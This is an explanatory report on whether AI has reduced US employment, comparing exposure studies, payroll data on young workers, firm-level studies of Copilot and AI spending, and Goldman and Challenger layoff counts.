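Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the decline to weaker hiring. Young workers did not leave or lose these jobs more often than before, so a count of job cuts would not show the decline.

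It is hard to say whether AI caused employers to hire fewer beginners after 2022, because they had several other reasons to do so. Among workers of all ages, employment in jobs exposed to AI has held up almost as well as in other jobs.

### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

Exposure studies measure AI's effect on jobs without relying on the reasons employers give. Researchers divide each occupation into tasks, estimate how many AI could do or speed up, and rank the occupations by the result, usually in five groups. They then compare how employment, hiring, pay or unemployment changed in the most and least exposed groups after AI tools spread. If AI is reducing the demand for workers, customer service, which ranks high, should fall behind construction, which ranks low.

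An occupation's ranking for AI exposure depends on the measure. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a comparison of seven measures, made by the Budget Lab at Yale and its partners. One measure put computer programmers in the 99th percentile for exposure and another in the 88th. Exposure is also scored by occupation, so two banks with identical staff get the same score even if only one of them has bought any AI.

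A bigger difficulty is that exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) found that people in exposed jobs earn more, are more likely to have a degree and are less likely to be unemployed. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out, just as technology companies were realizing they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn less on the job when their colleagues are at home.

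Any of these could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs without AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 research overview from a Stanford policy institute, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increases but before ChatGPT. The early models were also quite limited, so they are unlikely to have caused a sharp drop in 2022.

### Little change across the whole workforce

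The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the shares of workers in different occupations, which should change unusually fast if AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale. The lab published its first analysis with the Brookings Institution in October 2025. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had hardly moved since ChatGPT's release, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from those jobs.

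Later versions reached much the same conclusion. In February, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the job mix was not changing fast enough to suggest a major disruption, and that people who had worked in jobs exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes an update that still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. However, the effect looked somewhat sharper than in the first months after computers and the internet arrived.

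Unemployment has risen by similar amounts in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, which does not look like a wave of AI layoffs. According to SIEPR, the rate has gone up since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The comparison slightly understates the change in the most exposed group, which usually has lower unemployment and so probably had the larger proportional rise.

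EPI's *Class of 2026* makes a similar comparison among young people. Unemployment rose over three years for those with and without degrees, although graduates were considerably more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. EPI concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young people. That is reasonable for their unemployment in general, but AI could still have reduced hiring in some graduate jobs while something else raised unemployment in both groups.

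### The widening gap among young workers

The Stanford study uses records from the payroll company ADP. The study's main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. Because the records include age and job title, the researchers can study small groups that ordinary surveys barely cover.

The number of young workers fell 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three-fifths. If both groups had started with 100 people, the first would have ended with 89 and the second with 110. The study's main result is that 19% difference, measured relative to the less exposed group. It was 15% in July 2025. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in those most exposed occupations rose about 10%.

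Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by how people use AI, based on records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the software, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. They also found little difference in base pay, although their figures exclude bonuses and shares.

The researchers then checked other explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The middle three rows each adjust for one other difference between the jobs, and the last row adjusts for all three.

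| Adjustment | Gap at firms followed since 2018 | Gap at firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap in these data, but adjusting for education removes about half of it in one sample and more than two-thirds in the other. After adjustment for all three, the remaining gap is not statistically significant in either sample.

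Adjusting for education makes the study's estimate smaller. How much that weakens the finding depends on why education matters. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it should mainly affect jobs that need degrees, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect being studied. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate is better. The study also finds a gap among occupations where few workers have degrees, so problems specific to graduates are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

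The end of the pandemic boom also explains some of the fall. Compared with 2018 and 2019, the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They then lost about 30 points, which erased that gain and left them about 17 points below where they had started. They were back at their old level by late 2022, when a correction after over-hiring should have stopped, but they kept falling behind for more than three years.

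Excluding technology companies or computer occupations barely changes the result, so programmers alone don't account for it. Fortune (2026) lists critics' objections, including interest rates, over-hiring and remote work, and quotes Erik Brynjolfsson's answer: "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause of the employment gap. They also acknowledge that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. Earlier versions of the study used those estimates for their main result.

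### Where the Yale and Stanford findings conflict

Differences in who each study covers explain much of the apparent conflict between the Stanford and Yale results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Yale's measure covers workers of all ages, so a change that small could easily go undetected.

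Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update to the same data, shows that exposed jobs grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026 and the least exposed by 1.1%. The two groups of researchers therefore largely agree about the workforce as a whole.

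Yale's unemployment tests also can't detect people who have never had a job, because such people have no previous occupation whose exposure to AI could be measured. If companies stop hiring beginners, the unemployed may not appear any more exposed to AI.

The main disagreement is over how well the payroll records represent the country. ADP's sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed jobs than the economy does. The Stanford researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in the survey, a result consistent with no gap.

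The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this. Some of the young people whom banks and software companies did not hire may also have found office jobs at hospitals and schools outside ADP's sample. The evidence of a fall at white-collar companies is fairly convincing, but it does not justify applying the 19% figure to the whole country.

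Independent government records support the direction of the Stanford result. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them, while in less exposed industries it stayed stable. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates and other monetary policy.

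The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because these industries had fewer young employees left. If a company shrinks from 100 employees to 80 and still hires 10 people a year, its hiring rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### Why fewer hires look different from layoffs

American employers were already hiring little and laying off few people, which some economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Such a market makes it hard to find a first job, whether or not AI is a factor. According to another article in EPI's *Class of 2026* series, the low hiring rate is a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

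Economists Rodgers and Kassens tried to separate the causes of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*. They compared rising demand for AI skills with four other changes, including a general fall in job openings and losses in manufacturing, and associated about a third of the rise in unemployment with the demand for AI skills. This is only indirect evidence that AI is replacing workers, because an employer that wants people who can work with AI isn't necessarily replacing anyone.

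Studies of companies known to have bought AI provide better evidence. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, November 2026) covers 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code. The paper examines what happened when they added GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it.

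The study used the dates of contract reviews because firms that bought Copilot were already hiring more than other firms, which would have skewed a direct comparison. Large companies review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule, and it is easier to add a new product when the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. The firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, so a company with a review in March was probably much like one with a review in October, except that it had an earlier chance to buy.

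A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Only a minority of the reviewed firms bought Copilot because of the review, so Raymond and Dillon scaled up the hiring difference to estimate the effect on that minority. They estimated that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

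The firms' hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms did not lose or dismiss more people than before. Their total technical workforce did not change measurably in the first year, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is very few for a company with 8,000 employees.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI itself reduces hiring. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff afterwards. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft promote it.

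The Challenger report counts layoffs, so it would miss a fall in hiring, which a rough calculation suggests could be large. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had Copilot. If each of them had reduced hiring by 16 people a quarter, that would be about 54,000 fewer technical hires each quarter, nearly as many as the AI-attributed cuts Challenger counted in all of 2025. Many of those jobs would have been abroad, some of the people not hired would have found work elsewhere, and firms that bought Copilot for other reasons may have responded differently.

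AI explains only part of the slump in technology hiring. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider problems in technical occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. A study that attributes the entire fall to AI exposure will therefore overstate AI's effect.

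### Companies that spent heavily on AI and grew

Kharazian and colleagues found a much more positive result. They combined the expense management company Ramp's records of payments to AI vendors with Revelio Labs workforce data for 21,559 US firms. Over the two years after they started paying for AI, the heaviest spenders had 10.2% more employees, and 12% more entry-level employees, than similar firms that had not yet started. Firms that spent less showed no clear change.

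Both studies of adopting companies use Revelio's data, which come largely from online professional profiles, but they cover very different employers.

| | Raymond and Dillon | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5,414 multinationals | 21,559 US firms, including 5,633 that adopted AI |
| Average size | About 8,000 employees | 27 employees among the heaviest spenders |
| AI use | GitHub Copilot | Payments to any AI vendor |
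| Data through | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Comparison | Earlier and later contract reviews | Earlier and later adopters with similar AI spending |
| Main result | Technical hiring down 29% | Headcount up 10% at the heaviest spenders |

The heaviest spenders were 1,664 small firms with about 44,000 employees in total, so 10% growth means roughly 4,500 jobs, less than a third of the AI-attributed cuts in March 2026 alone. A young company that hires three people and a multinational that hires 16 fewer can both be responding to AI, but the multinational affects the job market more.

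It is also less certain that AI caused the growth. Companies that adopted AI were already growing faster, and about a third of them had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the others. Kharazian and colleagues tried to address this by comparing early adopters with later ones. But companies choose when to start buying AI. If a company raises money in June, it may both hire people and buy software in July, and the hiring that investors paid for would look like an effect of AI. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months that the study tested, the heaviest spenders' headcounts already differed from those of the comparison firms.

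The study is still evidence against the idea that companies using a lot of AI must be shrinking. Employees of Ramp and Revelio wrote it, and one of them, Lisa Simon, has also argued that AI lets companies hire less than usual. The study's findings and her argument can both be true if AI helps some firms grow faster while they need fewer people for the same amount of growth.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale drop in headcount at the largest companies through 2025. It also found that technology firms using the most AI had more employees. This is weak evidence that AI use increases headcount, because big companies can more easily afford to adopt AI. Total headcount can also stay level while a company replaces junior staff with people who build AI systems.

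### What job postings add

Raymond and Dillon found that employers advertised fewer technical jobs, but that postings stayed open for as long as before. The fall therefore seems to reflect weaker demand for workers, since postings should have stayed open longer if companies had simply struggled to find candidates.

The evidence is less clear across the wider economy. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that found no sign that AI adoption reduced companies' job postings. SIEPR also cites Indeed Hiring Lab data showing that postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year.

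More postings for developers do not necessarily help beginners, because companies may be looking for experienced people. Raymond and Dillon found that newly hired senior engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. AI may also have made postings a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them.

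### Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs

The investment bank Goldman Sachs publishes its own count of layoffs attributed to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's figures for the same months add up to 193,226, about 15,000 fewer. Like Challenger, Goldman counts only announced cuts for which the company cited AI as a reason.

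The source of the extra 15,000 in Goldman's count is unclear. Challenger's early 2026 reports double-counted 7,624 cuts, which could explain only about half of the difference even if Goldman had copied the error. Adding Challenger's 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts from 2025 would bring its total above Goldman's. The two counts nearly match for October, at about 1,200 and 1,265, so they must differ in earlier months. The gap hardly matters for most purposes, since both counts depend on what employers say.

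Goldman also tries to estimate what such a count leaves out. As of June, it estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects most. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of US employment. The monthly estimate is close to the 12,140 AI-attributed cuts a month that Challenger counted from January to October 2026. This is partly a coincidence, because Goldman estimates the net effect on jobs, while Challenger's count includes announcements that may never lead to layoffs.

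Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Lichtenberg adds that unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers in general, which fits the Stanford results. Industries that use more AI have also had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. Goldman calls that relationship statistically significant, but it has the same problem as the exposure studies because those industries also differ in other ways.

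The bank's view has become somewhat more pessimistic. In August, its analysts wrote that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). A memo that circulated in late October described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services as well.

Another October analysis by Goldman looked at people who had already lost their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and older were the worst affected and took about five weeks longer to find work. This is consistent with the Stanford finding that older workers as a group have kept their jobs, because layoffs can be rare among experienced workers and still be very harmful to those laid off.

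### Data centers and the job market in late 2026

AI is also creating work, most visibly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in the version Fortune reported in June. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure depends on how Goldman draws the trend and the layoffs exclude people companies never hired. An electrician's job at a data center also does little for a laid-off graphic designer, and it ends when the building is finished.

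These jobs helped support a weak labor market. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Without those gains, the November loss would have been about 21,000, though not all of that work was for data centers.

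HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was only 4.0%, down from 4.3% in March, even though hiring had stalled. Layoffs had also fallen since March, so the weakness was mainly in hiring. We would expect this if AI were letting companies manage with fewer new people, but also if employers were nervous about the economy, so we cannot separate the two explanations using national totals.

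The low number of layoffs may not last. Companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns, according to Goldman research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab also expects the next recession to be the big test, because it would give companies a stronger reason to adopt AI.
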